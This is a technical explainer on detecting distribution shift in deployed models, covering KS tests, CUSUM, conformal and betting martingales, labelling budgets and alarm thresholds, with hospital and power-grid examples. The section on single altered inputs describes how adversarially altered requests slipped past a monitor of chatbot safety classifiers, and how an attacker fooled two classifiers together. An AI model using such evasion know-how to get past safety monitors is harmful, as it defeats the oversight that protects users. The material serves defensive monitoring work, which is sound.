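*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", based on figures that leave out images the model got wrong from the start. Multiplying them by accuracy on clean images gives the approximate share of all images that each network gets right. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform random noise of up to the stated size:

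| Training | No noise | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% | 0.0% |
| On adversarial examples | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

Adversarial training is best under the heaviest noise. At a noise level of 0.03, about eight grey levels, it is nine points less accurate than ordinary training because it starts from a lower accuracy. Training with random noise does better up to 0.08 and lowers accuracy on clean images by less than a point, but it gives no protection against attacks. Whether the improvement under noise is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how noisy the inputs are.

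There is other evidence that adversarial methods can help. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing made a network substantially more stable under ordinary disturbances such as noise or blur, even though attackers had already bypassed the defence. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for recordings and cites earlier experiments in which adversarial training raised accuracy under several kinds of shift.

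Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase reliance on shortcuts, which is a reason to expect it to harm accuracy at some new sites. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites an argument that a model's resistance to small pixel changes is unrelated to its resistance to rotations and shifts. Koh and colleagues mention a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on real satellite images.

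The evidence that adversarial training improves accuracy on changed inputs is strongest when the changes resemble the attacks used in training, such as noise spread over the whole image. A new stain or patient population is a different kind of change, so a hospital should not assume that an adversarially trained model will be more accurate on it. To check, the hospital can train the same network with and without adversarial training, using several random seeds for each, and compare their accuracy on data from a hospital that was not used in training.

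Developers can also train models to handle natural changes in the input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes networks that learn how conditions such as snow alter an image, then generate difficult examples for training. In tests on street signs, classifiers trained this way did better against severe natural variation. The method requires examples of the change in advance, so it suits a planned switch of scanner better than a fault nobody has seen before.

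## Detecting a change in the inputs as data arrive

A hospital can test a model on another site's X-rays before buying it, but it may install a new scanner two years later, when nobody is testing the model. Correct answers for the new X-rays come late or never, so most monitors track the inputs. The simplest kind compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set from a period when the model worked well.

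### Comparing a batch with a reference set

A two-sample test compares two sets of data and estimates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when this probability is at most 5%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether a single number, such as the model's confidence in its answer, is distributed differently in the old and new data. For every possible value, it compares the share of each set that lies below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 20% of the old X-rays have a confidence below 0.7, compared with 35% of the new ones, and the gap is smaller everywhere else. The statistic is then 0.15. With 100 X-rays in each set, the threshold at the 5% significance level is about 0.19, so the test raises no alarm. With 200 in each set,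 the threshold is about 0.14, so the same gap raises an alarm.

Dolin and colleagues recommend this test for general use with moderate sample sizes, and the Anderson–Darling test when the shift may appear mainly in rare, extreme values. For comparing many numbers at once, they list the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a measure of similarity to check whether inputs resemble others from their own set more than they resemble those from the other set. The measure must be suitable for the data. They also warn that tests can easily miss a shift when each input has many values, as an image does.

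An assessor therefore has to decide what to compare. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried the raw pixels, a short list of features learned by another network, and the class probabilities that the model itself produces. They ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number and divided the 5% by the number of tests, a precaution called the Bonferroni correction. They also trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones and checked whether it did better than guessing. The simulated shifts on two small image datasets included noise, rotation, missing classes and adversarial examples. These are the shares of shifts that each method detected:

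| What the test used | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Learned features | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| The model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| A classifier for old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Tests on the model's own outputs, which a hospital already has, were the best at detecting shifts. But a clinic that takes four X-rays a day needs 25 days to collect 100 images and more than eight months to collect 1,000. With 100 images, the test on class probabilities detected 64% of shifts that altered every image but only 25% of those that altered one image in ten.

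A model's outputs can also stay the same when its inputs change. If a new scanner produces images that the model labels wrongly but with its usual confidence and mix of labels, a test on the outputs will not detect the change. Rabanser and colleagues thought this unlikely to happen by accident, and did not offer their method as a defence against an attacker who causes it deliberately.

Tests can also flag harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues split COIL-100, a set of object photographs, by viewing angle, using one half of the circle as reference data and the other as new data. The test detected the shift, but the model remained accurate. The test even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently. To find out whether a shift is harmful, the researchers suggest labelling the images that the old-or-new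 classifier is most certain are new, then checking the model's accuracy on them. This took far fewer labels than checking the whole batch. Because the method checks only the most unusual images, it can overstate the average loss of accuracy.

### Why a daily test goes wrong

Suppose a hospital tests its new X-rays every day for a change in distribution, at a 5% significance level, and the distribution stays the same. The probability of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the first false alarm comes after 20 days on average. A grid assistant that ran such a test on every five-minute cycle would average 14 false alarms a day.

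Dividing the 5% by 30 would hold the risk to 5% for the month, but each test would then need stronger evidence to raise an alarm, and the 5% limit would no longer be guaranteed from day 31. A daily test also discards the evidence from earlier days, so a small shift that makes every batch slightly unusual might not raise an alarm even after a year.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. It needs the distribution of an observation before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. The log-likelihood ratio, log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], is positive if the observation x is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before. Starting from S₀ = 0, the rule is

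Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)]),

with an alarm as soon as Sₜ reaches a threshold b.

If a reading usually varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the change would raise its mean to 0.5, the log-likelihood ratio for normal distributions is 0.5x − 0.125, where x is the reading. Readings of 0.4, −1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 contribute 0.075, −0.625, 0.475 and 0.325. The running total, which is reset to 0 whenever it would become negative, is therefore 0.075, 0, 0.475 and 0.8. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total and delay the detection of a real change.

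Before a change the total tends to fall, and afterwards it tends to rise. The average rise per observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how different f₁ is from f₀. This leads to two results:

- the average run length to false alarm is at least eᵇ
- the average detection delay is roughly b/D.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives both relations, and the delay formula becomes accurate as b grows. For a run length of 10,000, b = ln 10,000 = 9.21. If the mean shifts by m standard deviations and nothing else changes, D = m²/2. A shift of half a standard deviation (D = 0.125) therefore takes about 9.21/0.125 = 74 observations to detect, and a shift of a full standard deviation (D = 0.5) takes about 18. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 to b, which lengthens the delay by about 18 observations for the smaller shift and 5 for the larger.

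A Shewhart chart, which tests each reading separately, would need a limit of 3.72 standard deviations for the same run length. After a shift of half a standard deviation, about one reading in 1,550 would exceed that limit.

Both formulas are approximate. The eᵇ bound is cautious, and for the half-deviation monitor with b = 9.21, a standard approximation for normal data puts the actual run length near 140,000. Lowering b until the actual run length is 10,000 would shorten the delay to about 50 observations. Individual delays also vary a lot. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows a simulated stream whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see by eye. CUSUM detected the shift after 60 observations with b = 2, but raised a false alarm at observation 112 with b = 1.

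E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 as a practical rule, without proving it was the best. In a 1971 paper that *Beyond boundaries* (2024) calls seminal, Gary Lorden judged rules by their worst average delay, which *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) explains as the longest average delay that could occur, however the data behaved before the change. He proved that as false alarms become rarer, no rule can do much better than CUSUM by this standard. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any required run length, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts.

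These proofs assume that the operator knows both distributions and that observations are independent. A wrong guess about f₁ can delay the alarm. Suppose an operator designs the monitor for a shift of one standard deviation, and the real shift is half that. The average log-likelihood ratio is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the total does not tend to rise, and an alarm takes about 110 observations instead of 74. A monitor designed for a half-deviation shift detects a full one after about 25 observations instead of 18. Designing for the smallest harmful shift is therefore safer. A fall in the mean needs a second monitor, because low readings count as evidence of no change in the first.

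The assumption that readings are independent is the bigger problem for a power grid. On a hot afternoon, electricity demand stays high for hours, but CUSUM treats each five-minute reading as independent evidence. False alarms can then be much more frequent than expected from eᵇ. Xie and colleagues add that a grid goes through several phases after a line fails, starting with the inertial response of the generators, so no single f₁ describes the readings after the failure. An operator can reduce these problems by monitoring the error of a demand forecast instead of demand itself, because subtracting the forecast removes much of the predictable pattern.

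### A fair bet that nothing has changed

Some newer monitors need no guess about f₁. They work like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the inputs have changed. If the inputs have not changed, every bet is fair, meaning that the gambler's expected wealth after the bet equals the wealth before it. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, or a supermartingale if some of the bets are worse than fair.

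Someone playing a fair game is unlikely to become rich. Ville's inequality, from 1939, makes this precise:

probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the chance of reaching 20 in a fair game were more than 5%, a gambler who stopped there would end up with more than the starting wealth of 1 on average, and the game would not be fair. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% for as long as the monitor runs, however often it checks, whereas the daily test had a 79% chance of one in its first month.

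CUSUM is related to this game. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) averages 1, so a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by this ratio is fair. CUSUM in effect gives a new gambler one unit at every observation and tracks the richest. Each gambler has at most a chance of e⁻ᵇ of ever reaching eᵇ, which gives the bound on the run length. But new gamblers keep arriving, so one will eventually reach eᵇ by luck and cause a false alarm. With an average run length of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm within 4,000 observations is about 33% if false alarms come at a constant rate.

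A conformal test martingale bets on ranks, so it does not need to know f₀ either. The monitor reduces each input to one score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, and calculates p, the share of earlier scores that lie below the new one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler chooses a stake η before seeing the score, and the wealth is then multiplied by

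1 + η(p − 1/2).

With η = 1, a score higher than 90% of the others multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one higher than only 10% multiplies it by 0.6. These gains and losses average out if p is uniform. If scores have shifted upwards, high ranks become more common and the wealth grows.

After a shift, however, the new scores are added to the earlier ones and soon look ordinary. Shaer and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version in 2026 that ranks every score against a fixed reference set. Because the reference set is finite, the ranks are slightly wrong, and a gambler could profit from the error even when nothing has changed. To prevent that, the method reduces the payoff of every bet by an amount that depends on a margin of error, ε = √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of reference scores and δ is the chance that the margin is too small.

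With δ = 10%, the margin is 0.039 for 1,000 reference scores and 0.122 for 100. A steady bet gains only if the shift moves the average rank by more than this margin, which for normally distributed scores takes a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations with 1,000 reference scores and 0.44 with 100. A hospital with only 100 reference X-rays could therefore miss a moderate shift indefinitely. A steady bet also gains nothing from a change that spreads scores in both directions but leaves the average rank at 1/2.

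### Shifts that come after a long quiet period

The tax can also delay detection. Every bet loses money on average before a shift, so a gambler who has been betting for months may have to win back large losses before raising an alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that the delay of any constant bet grows in proportion to the time before the shift, provided the bet loses money during that time. Shaer and colleagues' method adjusts its bets and stops betting when the stake becomes small, but its delay still grew roughly in proportion to that time in the experiments.

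The October 2026 method divides the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each holds their share as cash until their starting time, so the gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. The shares add up to 1, so together the gamblers still play a single game that is fair or worse, and Ville's inequality still applies. Later gamblers get smaller shares. The one who starts at the first observation has 37% of the money and must multiply it by 54 to reach 20, while the one who starts after 4,000 observations has about 2.5 millionths and must multiply it by about 8 million. Since winnings multiply, the time this takes depends on the logarithm of that factor, which is only four times as large for the later gambler.

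Liu and colleagues compared the methods on simulated scores with a standard deviation of 1. These are the median delays, in observations, for three kinds of shift:

| Shift and method | No quiet period | After 600 quiet observations | After 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, 1 standard deviation: new method | 22 | 48 | 54 |
| Shaer and colleagues' method | 24 | 73 | 216 |
| Standard conformal martingale | 31 | 84 | 227 |
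| Sudden, 2 standard deviations: new method | 12 | 26 | 30 |
| Shaer and colleagues' method | 11 | 43 | 122 |
| Standard conformal martingale | 17 | 51 | 141 |
| Gradual, 0.015 per observation: new method | 65 | 81 | 88 |
| Shaer and colleagues' method | 64 | 98 | 179 |
| Standard conformal martingale | 67 | 104 | 197 |

The new method's delay grew with the logarithm of the quiet period, as the theory predicts, rising by 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time that period became e (about 2.72) times longer. The method has a large advantage when the shift comes late, as shifts in deployed systems usually do, but little or none when it comes immediately.

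Another test used photographs from ImageNet, followed by the corrupted versions in ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The score was a pretrained classifier's uncertainty. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean photographs before the corruption, the median delay was 51 images for the new method and 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. The new method detected 82% of the shifts within 100 images, and the two older methods detected none that quickly. Milder corruptions would presumably take longer to detect, but these experiments do not show how much longer.

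CUSUM needs only about 18 observations to detect a sudden shift of one standard deviation, and its worst-case delay does not depend on when the shift comes. The figure of 54 is higher partly because the distributions are unknown and partly because false alarms are limited more strictly, over the monitor's whole lifetime. Liu and colleagues prove that any monitor with such a lifetime limit must become slower as time passes, even if f₀ and f₁ are known. After t observations, the unavoidable delay is of the order of ln(t/α)/D, which is about 23 observations here for t = 4,000 and α = 5%.

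The full guarantee is weaker than 5% because the reference set might be unrepresentative. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%. False alarms were much rarer in simulations, where the method raised two in 1,100 streams of 4,500 unchanged observations. But the simulated scores were independent, so a grid operator cannot expect the same result from readings taken every five minutes.

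Memory limits how long the monitor can run. The version that uses less memory needed 0.8 GiB for 12,000 observations, which a grid assistant reaches in six weeks. Memory use grows with the square of the number of observations, so a full year would take more than 50 GiB. Restarting the monitor every month would avoid this, but each run would have its own chance of a false alarm, of up to 5%. If the twelve runs in a year were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 46%, even with a perfect reference set.

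### Betting on the error rate itself

If correct answers do arrive, a monitor can watch the model's errors and ignore shifts that do no harm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet against the claim that the expected error rate never exceeds a chosen limit, r. Let z be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. After each answer, the wealth is multiplied by

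1 + λ(z − r),

where the gambler sets the stake λ in advance. With r = 10% and λ = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 10% of answers are wrong, the average is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If fewer are wrong, the gambler loses money on average.

Suppose the error rate jumps to 30% and the monitor allows a 10% chance of a false alarm, so it raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 10. The logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.153 per patient on average, and the alarm comes after about 15 patients. But if the model ran on 100 patients with an error rate of 5% before the jump, the wealth has fallen to about a ten-millionth, and recovering that loss delays the alarm by another 105 patients.

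Timans and colleagues derive the same pattern in general, with the worst-case delay growing in proportion to the time before the shift. They reduce this delay in their experiments by basing the stake on the recent error rate. The gambler bets nothing while that rate is below the limit, and a shorter window gives recent errors more weight.

The guarantee does not assume a particular kind of shift or independent observations, which is an advantage over CUSUM for a power grid. It does require the expected error rate, given what has happened so far, to stay within the limit at every step. If the limit is 10% and a grid assistant is wrong 20% of the time during storms and 5% otherwise, an alarm during a storm is correct even if the yearly average is below 10%.

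One experiment mixed a growing share of house-number photographs into a stream of CIFAR-10 images. The model had to flag the house numbers as foreign, and the monitor watched its errors at 101 settings of the flagging threshold. Timans and colleagues compared betting with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm when the average error rate exceeds 10%. For each method, the table gives the mean delay and the share of settings at which more than 10% of runs ended in a false alarm:

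| Observations in the window | Running average | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| All so far | 408; 4% | 563; 0% |
| 200 | 180; 4% | 355; 0% |
| 50 | 77; 71% | 349; 0% |
| 10 | 37; 73% | 394; 0% |

The very short delays in the last two rows are misleading because a false alarm counts as a negative delay, so a monitor that often sounds too early gets a better average. But with a window of 200, the running average was about twice as fast as betting, and few settings had too many false alarms. On records of a ship's gas turbine wearing out, the running average with the same window took 293 observations on average to detect the change, compared with 419 for betting, and neither method raised a false alarm. An operator who can test many window lengths on realistic data might reasonably choose the running average. Betting is safer when nobody knows what the shift will look like, because its limit on false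 alarms does not depend on choosing the right window.

That limit applies to each setting separately. If an operator keeps switching to whichever threshold still looks safe, the guarantee no longer covers the sequence of choices. In all these experiments, the correct answer was available immediately after each prediction, but a hospital may wait months for it.

Dolin and colleagues propose using both kinds of monitor in turn. The hospital first tests for a change in the data. If it finds one, it collects labels, tests whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount, and then looks for the patients most affected. This approach needs fewer labels, but an input test will miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, so the hospital should also label a small random sample regularly.

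A hospital that monitors several scores, error rates and patient groups has to divide its false-alarm limit among them. Ten betting monitors with a 5% limit each could together have up to a 50% chance of raising a false alarm. Giving each a limit of 0.5% reduces that combined chance to at most 5% and raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 200. In the example with a 30% error rate, reaching the higher threshold would take only about 15 more patients.

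## Setting the alarm threshold and counting the full waiting time

The CUSUM monitor in the earlier example takes about 74 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. Detection latency is the same wait measured on a clock. If a person has to confirm an alarm before anyone acts on it, the wait has five parts:

- filling a window, if the monitor tests inputs in batches
- the statistical delay, meaning the further observations needed before the evidence passes the threshold
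- waiting for labels, if the monitor needs correct answers
- computing
- human review.

The time that observations take to arrive depends on the system:

| System | 74 observations | Batch of 200 | Window of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid assistant, one reading every five minutes | 6.2 hours | 16.7 hours | 4.2 days |
| Clinic with 200 scans a day | 8.9 hours | 1 day | 6 days |
| Clinic with 4 scans a day | 18.5 days | 50 days | 300 days |

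The 8.9-hour wait applies only if scans arrive around the clock. If the clinic does all 200 in an eight-hour day, it reaches 74 scans in about three hours. Monitoring a small group of patients takes longer. If one patient in ten belongs to the group, the larger clinic needs 3.7 days to collect 74 of the group's scans.

### Filling the window

When a shift starts partway through a batch of 200 scans, the first batch that contains only changed scans is complete between 200 and 400 scans later. A rolling window, which moves forward one input at a time, can allow an earlier alarm. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested rolling windows on four programs that classify chatbot requests as harmful or harmless. With a window of 100 requests, the alarm came an average of 39.7 requests after the change, when less than half of the window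 was new. The test was easy because the stream switched from harmless requests to mostly harmful ones.

Shortening the window can cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. One monitor used the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share) across the bins. With the usual threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch had 50 records, on 12.2 days on average with 150 records, and on 1.6 days with 200.

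Chance explains much of this. When nothing has changed, the average PSI for a batch of n records is roughly 9/n, assuming ten bins and a large reference set. That is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. The monitor checked 14 features, so with 50 records at least one was almost certain to exceed 0.2.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the maximum mean discrepancy both averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size, but the maximum mean discrepancy also almost never detected a real shift in the age column. The detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without a Bonferroni correction, so they do not support Singh's conclusion that the correction greatly reduces false alarms.

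### Computing, labels and people

Computing is usually the shortest part of the wait. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) evaluated monitoring software for drones that classify aerial photographs. The software generally detected more shifts with windows of 64 images than with windows of 16, though one test did well even with 16. The paper's timings cover only the calculation, not the wait for images. Methods that score each image separately don't need to collect a window and took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds, but at a true-positive rate of 95% their false-positive rate was at least 83%. Milliseconds may matter for a fast drone, but they hardly matter for a grid assistant that needs more than five hours to collect 64 readings.

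Labels can take far longer to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, drops by more than 5%. The alarm came soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but did not come within the simulation's 20 steps when labels were a month late.

If labels take 90 days to arrive, today's error rate describes how the model performed three months ago. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate error rates only up to the newest labelled case, but run input checks up to the present. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a quicker way to get labels, by having a language model extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. These labels can be wrong, so someone has to check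 a sample of them.

Human review adds to the waiting time. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. For two of them, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, and in the other the technical systems had changed, so images no longer reached the algorithm. Staff noticed through a weekly email and control charts. A monitor that only compares images would have had nothing to compare, so a hospital should also count inputs.

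If staff look at alarms once a week, an alarm waits three and a half days on average. A clinic with 200 scans a day processes 700 in that time, almost ten times the 74 that the monitor needed.

### What a higher threshold costs

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested three alarm thresholds on synthetic patients. They simulated 16 diseases with three random seeds each, for 48 runs. A CUSUM monitor tracked the gap in a risk model's error rates between patients with commercial insurance and patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. After 20 windows of 1,200 patients each, the simulation made the model miss more illness in the uninsured and Medicaid group. The thresholds were 4, 6 and 8 times σ, the standard deviation of the gap during the first eight windows.

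| Threshold | Shifts detected | Mean lag, detected shifts only | Mean lag, missed shifts counted as 20 windows | Windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 1.46 windows (about 1,800 patients) | 4.2 windows | 10 |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 2.50 windows (3,000 patients) | 5.4 windows | 21 |
| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2.87 windows (about 3,400 patients) | 6.4 windows | 52 |

Averaging only over detected shifts makes a monitor look faster than it is, because the longest delays are left out. Suppose a monitor detects nine shifts after 10 scans each and a tenth after 100, which gives a mean of 19. If it missed the tenth, the mean would fall to 10. In the simulation, each run continued for 20 windows after the shift, so a missed shift had a lag of at least 20 windows. Counting each missed shift as a lag of 20 windows more than doubles the mean at every threshold, and the result is still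 a lower limit. A fairer report would give the share of all shifts detected within a fixed number of observations.

The run length of 52 windows is also less reliable than it looks. It is the total of 576 quiet windows, 12 from each run, divided by 11 false alarms, which came from just three runs. At 6σ, all 27 false alarms came from runs with one seed, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from runs with another. The second seed had the noisiest quiet period, which gave it the highest threshold where the shift was hardest to detect. A threshold that works for one hospital's patients may therefore fail for another's.

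Leong found a similar problem with real text. One monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless requests from several sources. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong's main experiment also shows why a test needs a control stream. All 800 streams eventually raised an alarm, so counting every alarm as a detection would have given a perfect score. In 694 cases, the alarm came after the change and the control, a parallel stream without any change, raised no alarm. Of the other 106 cases, 68 had an alarm before the change and 45 had an alarm in the control stream, with seven cases in both groups.

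### Harmless shifts and hidden harm

Even a real shift in the inputs may not raise a model's error rate. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) applied an income-prediction model trained on Californians to other parts of the United States. The inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, so an alarm based on the size of the input shift would have treated the two places alike. But the model's error rate, which was 17.1% in California, was 14.9% in Washington and 27.8% in South Dakota.

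Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created harmless shifts by altering the internal features of two chest X-ray models in six ways that left the outputs the same. A monitor of the features raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the outputs never did. With visible changes to the X-rays, such as blur and brightness, the feature monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. Monitoring outputs therefore avoids some useless alarms, though it can still miss confident mistakes. The detector in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) is meant to respond only to harmful shifts in tabular data, but it still raised false alarms on a minority of harmless ones.

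*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tracked alerts from a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert was 9% in the week of each hospital system's first COVID-19 case and 11%, 15% and 21% in the next three weeks. Alerts per day rose by 43% from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, although the number of patients fell by 35%. A monitor could easily detect this rise, but without labels nobody could tell how many of the extra alerts were correct. The shift also had no single starting moment from which to measure the detection delay.

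Cao also simulated harm with no change in the inputs, by changing only which predictions were wrong. With a labelling budget of 1%, a method that collected extra labels only after unusual inputs appeared had still not detected the change after 200,000 cases in 153 of 500 runs.

### Why one altered input goes unnoticed

A monitor of the whole stream detects many small differences that add up, and a single adversarial input adds very little. In a window of 100 inputs, one input can change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by at most 0.01, while the alarm threshold is about 0.19. If the CUSUM monitor's running total is zero and its threshold is 9.21, a single reading would have to be almost 19 standard deviations above normal to raise an alarm. An attacker has no reason to send such a reading, and the model would already have acted on the input by the time an alarm came.

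Leong streamed 22 altered requests that had fooled one of the classifiers, and that classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The alterations had pushed the scores towards "safe", where ordinary requests also score. In a separate simulation, altered requests had to make up 20% of the traffic before the window test detected them in at least 80% of runs. CUSUM could detect a 4% share, but took about 930 requests to do so. For a grid assistant, that many requests would take more than three days to arrive and would include about 37 falsified readings.

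Catching a single altered input requires checking every input. Leong compared the classifier's score with that of a second classifier, which flagged 37 of the 49 attacked requests that the first had scored as safe. In a test on two closely related classifiers, an attacker who knew both fooled them both on 6 of the 13 requests that they had each originally flagged.

### Spending a limited labelling budget

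If a hospital labels one case in every 100 and a shift starts just after a labelled case, 99 cases pass before the next label. Cao proves that, for small labelling budgets, no rule that uses only past labels to decide which cases to label can avoid a worst-case wait of about 1/b cases, where b is the share of cases labelled in normal operation. This wait is added to the time needed to collect evidence.

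In Cao's alternative, unusual inputs trigger intensive labelling, but only the labels can raise an alarm. On the income data with a 1% budget, this method detected harmful shifts after 1,063 to 2,030 cases. The best method that used only past labels took about 3.5 times as long, and about 12 times as long with a 0.2% budget.

A combined method also uses past labels to decide which cases to label. When errors rose while the inputs stayed the same, it detected the change in all 500 runs at the 1% budget, after 9,614 cases on average. It was about as fast as the input-triggered method on harmful input shifts.

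Labeling stayed within budget only before a shift. In Washington, where the model had become more accurate, the input-triggered method used more than 99.7% of all labels. A hospital therefore needs a firm cap on labeling and has to accept slower detection once it reaches the cap. It could label five random scans a day and reserve enough staff time to label 100 randomly chosen recent scans when the inputs change.

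### Choosing a threshold from costs

A low threshold wastes staff time on false alarms, and a high one leaves more patients to a degraded model. Let M be the average number of observations between real shifts. Let R be the cost of reviewing one false alarm divided by the cost of leaving one observation to the degraded model. With the CUSUM approximations for delay (b/D) and run length (eᵇ), the cost per shift is

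b/D + R · M/eᵇ.

This is smallest when the run length eᵇ equals R · M · D. Suppose the larger clinic expects a shift of half a standard deviation (D = 0.125) once every 100,000 scans, or about every 16 months:

| R | Best run length to false alarm | Delay after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,250 scans (6 days) | 57 scans (6.8 hours) |
| 1 | 12,500 scans (2 months) | 75 scans (9.1 hours) |
| 10 | 125,000 scans (21 months) | 94 scans (11.3 hours) |

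A hundredfold difference in R changes the delay by less than five hours, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough here. Reviewing alarms daily instead of weekly would save about three days, far more than any choice of threshold in the table.

The formula assumes that the monitor eventually detects every shift, but in Roy and colleagues' simulation it missed some. Raising the threshold from 4σ to 8σ in that simulation prevented 8.3 false alarms per 100 windows but added at least 2,700 patients to the average delay. With one shift every 100 windows, the higher threshold would be better only if one review were at least as bad as leaving about 330 patients to the degraded model. Roy and colleagues recommend no default threshold. They advise choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and setting the threshold on quiet data from the hospital's own patients.

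### What to do when the alarm sounds

**If errors could do serious harm, staff should work without the model** while they look for the cause, but the hospital has to plan for the extra work. When one of the Mayo Clinic's algorithms failed to outline arteries in scans, specialists did it by hand and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

It helps to look for a data fault, such as a broken sensor or a renamed scan type, because the fault needs repair and retraining on corrupted data would teach it to the model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the observed changes on old labelled data, keeping data faults separate from changes in the population, and so can estimate how much performance a repair would restore.

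*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses a labelled random sample of recent cases to calculate an upper limit on the model's current error rate. If the limit is acceptable, the model stays in service with at most a minor correction. Otherwise people take over while engineers restore an older model or retrain. Suppose a hospital tolerates an error rate of 10%. With 4 errors in 100 scans, the 95% upper limit is about 9%, so the model can stay. With 6 errors the limit is about 11.5%, so people take over even though the measured rate is below 10%. These limits are for a single check. The paper uses a limit that stays valid over repeated checks, which requires more labels.

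**Recalibration may be enough if the model still ranks cases correctly.** If 30% of the patients assigned a 20% risk turn out to be ill, adjusting the probabilities may correct the error with far fewer labels than retraining needs.

Retraining makes sense if the relation between inputs and answers has changed and there are enough reliable new labels. Sadeghian and colleagues' method retrains only after it detects a shift and measures a loss of accuracy, and it tries the new model on part of the traffic before replacing the old one. In tests on 13 data streams, frequent retraining did best when its cost was low. At higher costs, their method beat three simpler ones at once on only four streams, and only within a limited range of costs. On a stream with corrupted data, it restored the old model but still scored below methods that simply retrained.

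Those scores weight all errors equally. A hospital that needs approval for each new version is closer to the high-cost case. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) suggests that retraining less often may reduce performance only slightly. Over nine years, one retraining and two recalibrations gave an average AUROC of 0.641, compared with 0.661 for retraining every year. Each retrained model also needs new attack tests and certificates before it goes into service.

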